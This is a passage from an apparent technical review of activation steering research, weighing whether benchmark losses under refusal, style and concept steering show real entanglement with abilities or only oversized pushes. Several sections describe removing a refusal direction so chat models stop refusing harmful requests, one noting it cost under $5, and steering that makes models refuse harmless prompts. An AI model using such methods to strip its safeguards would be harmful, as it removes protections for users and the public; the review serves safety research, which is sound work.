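The random vector in the table did almost no harm, which suggests that the losses depend on direction. Yang and colleagues made this vector by splitting the training examples into two arbitrary groups and subtracting one average from the other. They do not say that they matched its size to the other vectors, so it may have done less harm because it was smaller.

Their set-up follows *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), where the size of a push is a chosen factor times the largest activation along the vector. If activations reach 40 along a concept's vector but only 10 along a random one, a factor of 1 produces pushes of 40 and 10. Yang and colleagues' table also reports each method at the strength where it had its best overall score. For a vector that brings no benefit, this rule favours strengths that do little. The random vector's harmlessness in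 the table is therefore poor evidence that it would be harmless if pushed as hard as a concept's vector.

The signed-strength test by Yang and colleagues avoids the problem, because reversing a steering vector changes its direction but not its size. Weak steering had raised MMLU scores for some methods, but when they reversed the vectors, the gains disappeared or became losses. They take this as evidence of an interaction between the concept and the ability, not a general effect of small disturbances.

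This is the study's most direct evidence that direction matters, but it is narrow. The study ran the test only on the smaller model and MMLU, and it plots the results without giving numbers. The test also explains gains from weak steering, while the argument for shared machinery rests on losses. The gain may not involve knowledge, because the study scores MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the candidate answers. A vector that corrects a slight preference for one answer letter would therefore raise the score, and its reverse would lower it.

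When an improvement on exam questions is an average over hundreds of unrelated concepts, a component that the vectors share is a more likely cause, because there is no obvious reason why each concept should help. That component may come from the way the language model wrote the paired responses. Results for individual concepts would help to separate this explanation from a specific link between a concept and an ability, which should make some concepts affect the ability much more than others.

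The choice of targets limits the study further. The 500 concepts come from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which Wu and colleagues say are often skewed towards individual tokens and miss higher-level abstractions. Most are closer to topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, than to dispositions, such as refusal or honesty. Steering a model to talk about a bridge is likely to make its answer to a cooking question less relevant, however the model is organised internally. Refusal, by contrast, determines whether the model answers at all, and may draw on judgements that other tasks need.

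SteerScope is therefore most useful to an argument about refusal as a large collection of unrelated concepts for comparison. Side effects generally grew with steering strength across its adjustable methods, and Wu and colleagues had already found that responses became steadily less relevant to the instruction as they steered harder, whatever the method. So steering towards concepts with no evident link to an ability can also lower performance. A loss under refusal steering is evidence of a special link between refusal and an ability only to the extent that it exceeds the loss from equally strong steering towards such concepts.

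Raj nearly made this kind of comparison for dispositions. At each of 109 steering settings, Raj tested 20 random vectors matched for length, 20 vectors with shuffled labels, and further random vectors matched for disruption on unrelated prompts. But Raj reports only how far these controls moved the target behaviour, not how they affected GSM8K scores. The size of the push may matter, since larger pushes did more damage to the models' predictions on ordinary text (rank correlation 0.82). Running GSM8K with the same control vectors would show how much of the ten-point fall in arithmetic depends on the dispositions.

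## Loss of coherence and pushes that are too large

A large enough push in almost any direction will ruin a model's arithmetic, even if that direction has nothing to do with arithmetic. The main reason is that the model normalises activations, rescaling them to about the same length before each layer's attention part or MLP processes them.

### How a push crowds out everything else

Suppose an activation has length 100, and a researcher adds a push of length 100 at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new length is √(100² + 100²), or about 141. The next layer rescales the result to length 100, which shrinks every component to about 71% of its size. If a component of 10 represented a number in a sum, rescaling alone would reduce it to about 7.1, even though the push doesn't overlap with that component.

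In general, an orthogonal push k times as long as the activation shrinks everything else to 1/√(1 + k²) of its normal size:

| Length of push, relative to the activation | What remains of every other component |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 100% | 71% |
| 200% | 45% |
| 500% | 20% |

Small pushes do almost no damage, but the damage grows quickly as the push gets larger. Later layers don't repair it because the push stays in the residual stream and makes the total vector longer, so their updates make up a smaller share of it.

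Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as the steering applied to every token of a standard transformer grows without limit, the output stops depending on the prompt. The model then makes the same prediction after an arithmetic problem as after a poem. This holds for any nonzero steering vector, so a total loss of arithmetic at extreme strength is not evidence that arithmetic and the steered behaviour share representations.

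The same result helps explain why strongly steered text is often repetitive. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models towards joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". If such words are the most likely whatever the model has just written, it will keep writing them.

### How far is out of range

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses steering strength as a fraction of each activation's length, because activation lengths differ between layers and models. On that scale, the push in the example has a strength of 1, the highest the study tests.

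Whether a length of 141 is abnormal depends on the model. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, across questions and answers from TruthfulQA, the standard deviation of activation length was at most 8.5% of the mean in the later layers of its four main models. If the mean is 100, a length of 141 is at least 4.8 standard deviations above it. But in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found a standard deviation of about 53% of the mean three-quarters of the way through the layers of Gemma-2-9B, so a length of 141 would be unremarkable there.

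The push also turns the activation by 45 degrees, and ordinary text may never produce an activation that points that way. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases a model of capability loss on this idea. It assumes that normal activations occupy a limited region, and that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further steering moves it from that region. Because the decline is assumed, a fall in scores that fits the model doesn't confirm that leaving the region caused the fall.

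Aparin and Gaintseva tried to separate the effects of length and angle. They steered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, turning each activation until its cosine with the steering direction reached a set value. In one version they let the activation grow longer, as ordinary addition does, and in another they restored its original length. At large angles, restoring the length raised perplexity and lowered MMLU scores, which suggests that the extra length was not the problem. At a cosine of 0.7, which is close to the value in the worked example, making activations 20% longer than normal reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and barely changed the target behaviour.

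They suggest that a strong push at a fixed length leaves too little room for other information. That can't be the whole explanation, because the next layer normalises its input, which makes that input the same in both versions. The two versions differ only once that layer adds its update to the stream. An update of length 20 is 20% as long as a stream of length 100, but 14% as long as a stream of length 141. If the turned activation causes the layer to compute a bad update, that update may therefore have less effect on a longer stream.

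Restoring the original length made little difference when every token was pushed by the same distance. Turning every token by the same angle did far more damage than pushing by a fixed distance, with or without restoring the length. The first token of the prompt may explain the extra damage. In Llama and Qwen models its activation is unusually long, and other tokens attend to it by default. If its length is 1,000 and the others have length 100, a perpendicular push of 100 units turns the others by 45 degrees but the first token by only about 6. A fixed angle turns the first token as far as the rest, so it could disturb a token that all the others rely on.

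### Where the damage starts

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also worked out how prediction error grows under small pushes. They analysed a simplified model that has learned the probabilities in its training text perfectly. Its error is already as low as it can be, so a push in either direction can only raise it. For small pushes, the increase is proportional to the square of the steering strength, α, so doubling the strength quadruples the increase. They then steered real models and measured the error on a million tokens of web text. Plotted against α, the error formed the predicted U-shape around zero and levelled off at high strengths, where the output no longer depended on the prompt.

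The size of the push alone would produce a loss that starts slowly and then steepens. But in the paper's simplified model, the loss follows α² for every vector, and the vector's direction only determines how steep the curve is. A vector that overlaps with an ability could therefore produce the same slow start, so a slow start is not evidence against a specific link.

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, measured where the steep loss of coherence begins in Gemma-2-2B. They compared four kinds of steering vector: a difference of means, the direction of a single sparse autoencoder feature, and two kinds computed to produce chosen changes in the features. They scaled all the vectors to length one, so a strength of 40 moves the activation about the same distance with every method.

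Perplexity on web text began to rise sharply at a strength of about 40 for all four methods, though the single-feature vectors did more harm than the others at lower strengths. Scores on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question, stayed close to normal at strengths below 50, fell steeply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero. Guessing would score far above zero, which suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers.

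The four methods share a threshold, which suggests that distance causes the damage. However, the methods targeted the same concepts, so their vectors may have pointed in similar directions, and Soo and colleagues did not test random vectors. Their exam curves also average over only three targets (anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories), which could hide a target that damaged the model much earlier than the others.

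At low strengths, three of the four methods slightly raised MMLU-Pro scores. Soo and colleagues suggest that a weak push may act as helpful noise, but Yang and colleagues' reversal test on the same model counts against this.

The steering strength that works best for a behaviour can be above the threshold at which exam scores start to drop. Soo and colleagues list 80 as the optimal strength for steering Gemma-2-2B towards expressions of love, but exam scores were already dropping at that strength. They judged the steered text on completions of only 33 tokens. A researcher who chooses a strength by reading short samples may therefore test arithmetic on a model that is already damaged, and mistake the damage for evidence that the behaviour and arithmetic share representations.

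### Fourteen styles and 171 exam questions

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a steering tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, at the strength Goodfire recommends. A user describes a behaviour in plain words, and the tool generates examples with and without that behaviour, finds sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them, and chooses new values for those features.

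They used it to give two Llama models 14 styles, such as humorous, technical and diplomatic. The models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, writing out their reasoning before each answer. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well they matched the requested style.

| Model | Condition | Style | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Neither | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
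| 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B | Steering | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B | Neither | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B | Steering | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Compared with prompting, steering lowered accuracy from 66% to 46% on the smaller model and from 87% to 73% on the larger one. The drop varied greatly between styles. On the smaller model, accuracy fell to 25% for an educational style, 32% for a humorous one and 33% for an emotional one, but stayed at about 61% for concise, diplomatic and persuasive styles. On the larger model, a motivational style lowered accuracy the most, to 36%.

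Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the loss comes mainly from the way steering edits activations, rather than from the styles themselves, because prompting for the same styles did not lower accuracy. But the prompts hardly changed the style, which weakens the comparison. On the larger model, prompting raised the style score by 0.02, while steering raised it by 0.48. A prompt that changed the style as much as steering did might also have lowered accuracy.

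The smaller model's results with steering and prompting combined are better evidence for their view. Adding a prompt to the steering raised the style score from 3.34 to 3.86 and accuracy from 46% to 53%. If the styles interfered with the exam, a stronger style should have lowered accuracy. The educational style also reduced the smaller model's accuracy to the level of guessing, and it is hard to see why that style in particular should stop a model from answering exam questions.

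Representations could still overlap even if the styles themselves are not to blame, because a prompt could avoid either a harmful overlap or an oversized push. Distinguishing the two would have required weaker pushes and random features at the same strength, but Sprejer and colleagues tested only one strength and no random features. The differences between styles may also come from the size of the push rather than its direction, because Auto Steer chooses feature values separately for each style and may have pushed harder for the styles that reduced capabilities more.

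Much of the drop in accuracy seems to have come with a loss of coherence. Responses with coherence scores near 1 were correct only 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for those scoring 5. If the smaller model's accuracy rises linearly from 33% to 70% over that range, its fall in coherence under steering would correspond to a drop in accuracy of about 21 points. The measured drop from the unsteered model was 18 points. This check is rough because steering produced most of the incoherent responses, but it suggests that a separate loss of knowledge accounts for little of the drop.

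Across individual responses, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was about 0.30 for both models, so coherence accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in whether an answer was right. The correlation is weak partly because answers are scored only as right or wrong, and a coherent response can still contain an error. Sprejer and colleagues take the correlation as evidence that steering disrupts the computation behind the reasoning as well as the surface of the text.

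But incoherence could lower the score in two simpler ways. They counted a response as wrong if it had no valid answer tag, and most such responses were incoherent. The model's answer also depends on the reasoning it has already written, so a garbled step can spoil an answer that it could have given directly. This is plausible because Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU scores held up after free text had broken down. Running the same 171 questions without written reasoning would show how much of the 18-point drop remains.

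### Weighting a push by its direction

If size were all that mattered, pushes of equal length would do equal harm. Nguyen and colleagues propose a measure in which direction matters too. Let h be the activation before steering and x the activation after it. For any feature direction f, steering changes the activation's component along f by f · (x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over the non-target features gives what they call collateral damage:

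collateral damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ sets the penalty for moving in each direction. In two dimensions, for example, if Σ gives a weight of 0.9 to the first axis and 0.1 to the second, a one-unit step along the first axis has nine times the penalty of the same step along the second. Nobody can list all of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from 100,000 tokens of web text. The estimated Σ gives high weights to directions along which ordinary activations have large components.

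The measure's strong correlation with accuracy (beyond −0.9) says little about these weights, because the points behind it come from one model, which they steered with two methods at a range of strengths. For plain addition, x − h is αv, so the formula becomes

collateral damage = α² × vᵀΣv

For a fixed steering vector, vᵀΣv is constant, so the measure is that constant times the square of the steering strength. If accuracy falls steadily as steering gets stronger, accuracy will correlate with the measure whatever weights Σ contains. The estimated Σ also covers the target direction, so the measure counts part of the intended change as damage.

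A fairer test would keep the size of the change fixed and vary its direction. Aparin and Gaintseva came close to this by holding an activation's length and its cosine with the steering direction constant while turning the rest of the activation towards various other directions. Random directions raised perplexity least, directions for concepts from related datasets raised it more, and the directions along which activations vary most raised it most. This supports the idea behind Σ, that changes in some directions do more damage than changes in others.

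A steering vector that leans towards high-variance directions can do more harm than a random vector of the same length, even if it has no special link to any one ability. This is another reason not to rely on random vectors alone as a control.

Nguyen and colleagues also built a steering method, COAST, around their measure. It searches for the activation with the least collateral damage among those that have the original length and a chosen alignment with the steering direction. They compared it with Slerp, which rotates the activation to the same alignment by the shortest route and ignores Σ. The target was a safety-related behaviour, and the success rate is the share of test prompts on which steering changed it as intended. The figures below are averages over a range of steering strengths, and accuracy covers six benchmarks.

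| Model | Success, rotation | Success, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The two methods never differ by more than about a third of a point in average accuracy. COAST scored higher on GSM8K arithmetic problems in all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but with 100 problems per test and six benchmarks to choose from, that difference could easily be due to chance.

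The near tie is poor evidence that the weights in Σ fail to capture what causes capability loss. If they do capture it, a method that uses them should beat one that ignores them, but the two methods compared here make almost the same edit. COAST starts from the rotated activation and, in these experiments, takes a single small step to reduce the damage.

Both methods also limit how far they move each activation, because they multiply the chosen alignment by the activation's existing alignment. If an activation's cosine with the steering direction is 0.1, its new cosine must be between −0.1 and 0.1, so the activation turns by at most about 11 degrees and moves by at most 20% of its length. An activation at right angles to the direction doesn't move at all. Edits this small barely shrink the other components, so accuracy probably wouldn't fall much with or without Σ. This may also be why preserving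 length did no obvious harm here, even though Aparin and Gaintseva found it harmful at large angles.

The comparison with plain addition is more informative about entanglement. On Gemma-2-9B, plain addition reached a success rate of 30–40% only with a 10–20% drop in benchmark performance. Across the models, COAST had an accuracy advantage of up to 20% over plain addition at the same success rate. COAST's gentler edit avoided that part of the loss while changing behaviour by the same amount, so the loss came from the steering method and was not necessary for the change in behaviour.

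## Refusal steering and benchmark scores

The claim that refusal is entangled with general ability goes back to work by O'Brien and colleagues, who amplified a single sparse autoencoder feature for refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small model. The model then refused dangerous requests far more often, but did much worse at exam questions and arithmetic.

Fifty-two features were active on at least two tokens of the model's refusal to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. When the researchers clamped each one at 12, feature 22373 raised refusals the most. They also tried to make the model refuse with a system prompt telling it to avoid harmful content, and with attention steering, which made 64 of the model's 1,024 attention heads give more weight to that prompt.

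The refusal rates below are for WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts in which dangerous requests often come disguised as role play.

| Condition | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 63.8% | 69.1% |
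| Feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

The autoencoder itself did little harm to benchmark scores. With it in place but no feature clamped, the model scored 66.5% on MMLU, 66.3% on TruthfulQA and 85.7% on GSM8K.

### A preference for the letter C

O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals among the benchmark answers and found none. Scores fell in every MMLU subject, including those with no dangerous content. The steered model also chose answer C far more often than any other letter, although the correct answers are spread almost evenly across the four.

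That bias could account for the whole fall in MMLU. Suppose the model answers C to three-quarters of the questions whatever they ask, and answers the rest as well as before:

0.25 × 68.8% + 0.75 × 25% = 36.0%

The model got this score. The bias would also pull every subject towards 25%, the score expected from guessing, so the subjects with the highest scores would lose the most. Marketing fell from 89% to 41%, while college mathematics fell only from 35% to 30%. Mathematics still lost half of its ten-point margin over guessing.

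Some subjects don't fit the formula. It predicts scores of about 38% for the three school history subjects, but they fell to between 25% and 27%. It predicts 39% for the miscellaneous trivia questions, but they stayed at 57%. The history questions quote long passages, while most of the trivia questions take up a line or two, so the damage may grow with the amount of text the model has to read while steered.

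A preference for answer C can't explain the lower arithmetic score, because GSM8K isn't multiple choice. The model writes out its working and is prompted to end with the answer. In one problem, a building has 15 floors with 8 units each, and three-quarters of the units are occupied. The steered model answered that 270 units were empty, instead of 30.

The letter bias and the wrong sums may still have a common cause. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that under extreme steering the output no longer depends on the prompt. A model that answers C regardless of the question has partly lost that dependence, and it could also fail to use the numbers in a word problem correctly. This explanation needs no special link between refusal and arithmetic. O'Brien and colleagues say that the steered model remained coherent overall, but they report no coherence scores, so garbled working may also explain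 some of the wrong sums.

### Refusing more without losing arithmetic

Comparing steering with the system prompt partly tests whether readiness to refuse itself lowers the scores. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The model refused 55% of the harmless questions with the prompt and 46% when steering the feature at 12, yet the prompt left MMLU and GSM8K scores almost unchanged. The test is only partial because the prompt raised refusals on WildGuard much less than the feature did.

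Attention steering is better evidence for a link between refusal and ability. It edits the model differently from feature steering, but at almost the same refusal rate as feature steering at 10, it lowered MMLU and GSM8K scores by almost the same amounts. When O'Brien and colleagues chose only from heads that barely affected multiple-choice answers, refusals hardly rose. We would expect this if the model could not refuse much more without losing ability.

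But other results in the same paper show that it can. The researchers clamped feature 22373 and a second refusal feature together at 4 and tested the model against an attack that appends computer-generated text to harmful requests. The attack's success rate fell from 54% to 13%, while GSM8K rose by two points and MMLU fell by three. With the features clamped at 6, the attack succeeded 3% of the time, and GSM8K was within a point of its unsteered score.

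The researchers then repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, using two refusal features, 22992 and 28305. The refusal rates are again for WildGuard.

| Feature | Setting | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 22992 | 1.0 | 66.3% | 4.8% | 67.1% | 80.7% |
| 22992 | 2.5 | 76.5% | 7.9% | 62.0% | 38.9% |
| 28305 | 1.0 | 67.5% | 5.4% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
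| 28305 | 2.0 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 28305 | 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 28305 | 3.0 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |

Steering with either feature can raise refusals of unsafe prompts to 76.5%, and the two features give similar refusal rates on safe prompts. At that level, one lowers the model's GSM8K score by 40 points and the other by about 2. Most of the 40-point drop therefore comes from the particular feature and how strongly the researchers steered with it, since the model can refuse just as often without losing those points.

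The arithmetic loss is also sudden. Raising feature 28305 from 2.5 to 3.0 increases refusal by 2 points and lowers the arithmetic score by 54, while MMLU falls by only 6. As in Izawa and colleagues' experiments, long answers fail well before single-letter ones, which looks more like a breakdown in generating free text than a loss of knowledge.

The paper's main results list Llama as refusing 60.65% of harmless XSTest prompts at a steering setting of 2.5, but the appendix gives 8.00%, the same as without steering. The higher figure is probably a copying error, since it matches the GSM8K score at that setting.

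### Amplifying philosophy instead

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether these side effects are specific to refusal steering by amplifying a feature for Western philosophy in Phi-3 Mini. When asked how to cancel a mobile phone subscription, the model discussed Kant's idea of a self beyond appearances. When asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, it said that "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing" had created them. Benchmark scores also fell, in some cases by more than under refusal steering.

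The two interventions are fairly well matched in size because the researchers' autoencoder gives every feature direction the same length. Clamping either feature to the same value therefore moves an activation equally far wherever both features were inactive, as they probably are in most arithmetic problems.

The paper offers two explanations for the losses. The abstract suggests that refusal features may be more entangled with general capabilities than researchers had thought, while the discussion of the philosophy feature attributes the losses to "limitations in feature steering writ large". The philosophy control supports the second explanation. If amplifying the philosophy feature does as much damage as amplifying the refusal feature, the damage is no reason to think that refusal has a special connection to arithmetic. The researchers also suggest that the features they studied lack modularity,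 which would mean that many features, including refusal, are entangled with ability. But steering too strongly would also make any feature look entangled.

A single control feature can't show whether steering refusal lowers benchmark scores more than steering a typical feature does, and the philosophy feature is not an ideal control. The researchers found it among the features active in the Molotov cocktail refusal, and it changed how often the model refused. In a sample of 250 prompts, clamping it at 12 lowered refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 34% and raised refusals of safe ones from 6% to 30%, perhaps because the classifier counted philosophical digressions as refusals. Testing a few dozen features with no connection to the Molotov response would settle the question.

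Amplifying even those features linked to an ability can reduce it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) amplified the three features that its method associated most strongly with reasoning in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The last score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. Steering without an autoencoder can also harm performance. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that difference-of-means refusal vectors raised perplexity on web text in three models, from 12.8 to 17.6 in Gemma 2 2B.

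O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying the refusal feature's existing value instead of fixing it. At a factor of 100, Phi-3 Mini refused 33% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 22%, but its MMLU and GSM8K scores barely changed. At 1,000, MMLU fell to 0.3% and GSM8K to 19%. Multiplying zero has no effect, so the researchers take the losses as a sign that the feature is present in benchmark questions. But they multiplied the value before the autoencoder discards all but its 32 strongest features, when almost any text gives a feature some small value. The losses therefore don't show that the model uses the refusal feature to solve maths problems.

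### A newer method with smaller losses

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a model refuse much more often with a smaller fall in its benchmark scores. They steered Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an Alibaba model without chat training, and tested it on harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. Explicit refusals rose from 4% to 64%, and harmful responses fell from 90% to 26%. The model's score fell from 50.0% to 45.4% on MMLU-Pro and from 40.0% to 35.1% on GPQA. Both scores returned almost to normal when the method steered only on prompts that looked risky.

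Their method edits activations only while the model generates its answer, and it amplifies refusal features only at the first few tokens. Steering therefore doesn't affect how the model processes the question, which may be one reason the losses are smaller than in Phi-3 Mini. A direct comparison is unreliable, though, because the models and tests differ.

The remaining loss is weak evidence of entanglement because the method can cause it even if refusal and knowledge don't overlap. Besides amplifying refusal features, the method lets the unsteered model begin an answer, finds the features that most support that answer, and sets them to zero. This weakens harmful answers to harmful requests, but it can also weaken correct answers to exam questions.

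Ding and colleagues' random control left both scores unchanged, but it switched features off instead of amplifying them. Only 128 of the autoencoder's 20,480 features are active at a time, so most of the randomly chosen features were already inactive and the control changed very little.

### Removing the direction

Removing a refusal direction usually lowers benchmark scores far less than amplifying a feature does. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed one from each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Llama-3 8B then refused 1% of harmful requests, down from 95%. The table gives scores before and after removal for the largest model in each family and for Qwen 7B, whose arithmetic score fell the most.

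| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |
| Average change, all 13 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −3.2 |

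Most of the changes in MMLU and GSM8K scores are too small to distinguish from noise. Qwen 7B is an exception on both tests, and Yi 34B is an exception on MMLU.

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of the benchmark's questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, and models trained to be cautious tend to challenge such questions. Asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B replied that there is no conclusive evidence that they are. After the refusal direction was removed, it offered reasons why governments "might not openly acknowledge the truth". Arditi and colleagues note that *Shadow Alignment* (2023) found a similar drop after training safety behaviour out of models. Because a different method produces a similar drop, the cause is probably the change in behaviour rather than damage from editing activations.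 The drop is the best evidence in these experiments that refusal is connected to something else a benchmark measures, though that may be a habit of contradicting false premises rather than knowledge.

The losses elsewhere are small partly because the researchers rejected any direction whose removal noticeably changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. The scores therefore show that each model had at least one refusal direction that could be removed with little loss in performance. They don't show how much performance would have dropped if the researchers had removed the rejected directions.

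### Why a fixed push does more damage

O'Brien et al. increased refusal and Arditi et al. reduced it, and they used different models and kinds of direction. Any of these differences could explain the gap between their results. Arditi et al. also made a cleaner comparison, between two ways of reducing refusal with the same directions. One method removed the direction, and the other subtracted the full difference-of-means vector from every token. Both cut Llama-3 8B's refusal rate to 1%.

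They then measured prediction error on web text, and subtraction raised it more than removal did in all 13 models. The average increase was about 0.004 for removal and about 0.16 for subtraction, which correspond to increases in perplexity of 0.4% and 17%.

For example, suppose harmful requests have an average projection of 10 onto the refusal direction and harmless text has an average of 1. The difference-of-means vector then has a length of about 9.

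| Text | Original reading | After subtraction | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless text | 1 | −8 | 0 |

Subtracting the refusal direction and removing it both make later layers treat a harmful request as harmless. But subtraction also shifts activations on harmless text by 9 units, to a value the model may never produce in ordinary use, while removal shifts them by only 1. This difference matters for benchmark scores because benchmarks consist almost entirely of harmless text. Clamping a refusal feature at a high value has the same drawback as subtraction.

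The asymmetry therefore doesn't require entanglement, and it counts against one form of it. If arithmetic depended on the information along the refusal direction, removing that information should have clearly lowered GSM8K scores, but in most of the models any drop was too small to distinguish from noise. The other forms remain possible because an edit of 1 unit is too small to reveal a modest overlap with directions that arithmetic uses, and may be too small to disrupt later layers that process refusal and arithmetic together.

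Some abilities may depend on the refusal direction even if these benchmarks don't show it. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful prompts already activate the direction in base models, before any chat training, and they acknowledge that it may represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Recognising danger is of little use in solving arithmetic problems, so a test of dependence would need a task such as sorting harmful messages from harmless ones.

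The asymmetry is a problem for developers who want a model to refuse more. Removal can only take refusal away, so they have to push the model's activations towards refusal, which risks greater damage to its abilities. Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model with less than $5 of computing.

### A model that loses arithmetic after removal

Removing refusal directions can substantially lower a model's benchmark scores. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) removed them from four models. In three, MMLU and GSM8K scores fell by less than 2 points or did not fall. In Phi4-Mini, another small Microsoft model, MMLU fell by 22.4 points and GSM8K by 28.1.

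Each refusal direction was chosen only for how well removing it produced harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues' check on harmless prompts might have ruled out the direction chosen for Phi4-Mini.

Siu and colleagues then made a narrower edit. The full version removes the direction from the initial token representations and from the output of every attention block and MLP before a chosen layer. The narrow version edits only 38% of these components and uses about half of the direction's coordinates. In Phi4-Mini, it kept 93% of the effect on refusal, while MMLU fell by only 2.0 points and GSM8K by 1.4.

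Siu and colleagues describe Phi4-Mini as the model whose refusal direction is most entangled with its capabilities. Their results fit a fairly weak entanglement, in which other components use the same direction to carry information the model needs for exams and arithmetic. The narrow edit leaves most of that information intact. If the model needed the refusal signal itself for these tasks, the narrow edit should have lowered its scores much more, because it removes most of the signal's effect.

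The large loss could also occur without any shared information. Suppose every text in Phi4-Mini has a large constant reading along the direction, say 30 for harmless text and 40 for harmful requests. Removal sets both to zero, so it moves harmless text by 30 units, three times as far as subtracting the difference between them would. The narrow edit would avoid this large shift if most of the constant came from components outside the edit. To test this explanation, a researcher could set the reading to its harmless average of 30 instead of zero. If the scores recovered while refusal stayed low, the large loss would have come from an abnormal reading rather than missing information.

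### Eleven directions for refusal

Each edit in these experiments treats refusal as a single direction or feature, but a model can decline a request for many reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests with missing information and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly orthogonal.

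Steering along almost any of the 11 directions made the three models the researchers tested refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The directions differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. One derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while one derived from crime produced moral objections. The researchers conclude that the directions act as a single control. The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, since any two directions look alike once a model refuses everything, but the researchers report the same trade-off at weaker strengths.

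Removing the directions separated them much more clearly than adding them did. For each model, the researchers counted how many previously refused harmful prompts it stopped refusing. In Gemma, removing any single direction stopped at most 14% of the refusals, but removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81%. In Qwen-7B, single directions stopped between 1% and 74%, and the mixture stopped 87%. This may be because adding a direction only needs to trigger one route to refusal, while removal has to block every route the model might take.

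Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a core of features shared by the different kinds of refusal, and other features specific to particular topics or styles. They also cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found refusal features that stay dormant until a researcher suppresses earlier ones. If removing one refusal direction leaves a model's arithmetic score intact, this may therefore mean only that this part of the refusal mechanism is separate from arithmetic.

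Joad and colleagues did not run MMLU or GSM8K. The two Llama features have the same effect on refusal but very different effects on arithmetic, so the 11 directions may also differ in their effects on arithmetic. Removing the mixed direction would be a stricter test of whether refusal and arithmetic are separate than any used so far, because it disables more kinds of refusal at once. If GSM8K scores still did not fall, it would be much harder to argue that refusal and arithmetic depend on the same representations.

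## Honesty steering and factual accuracy

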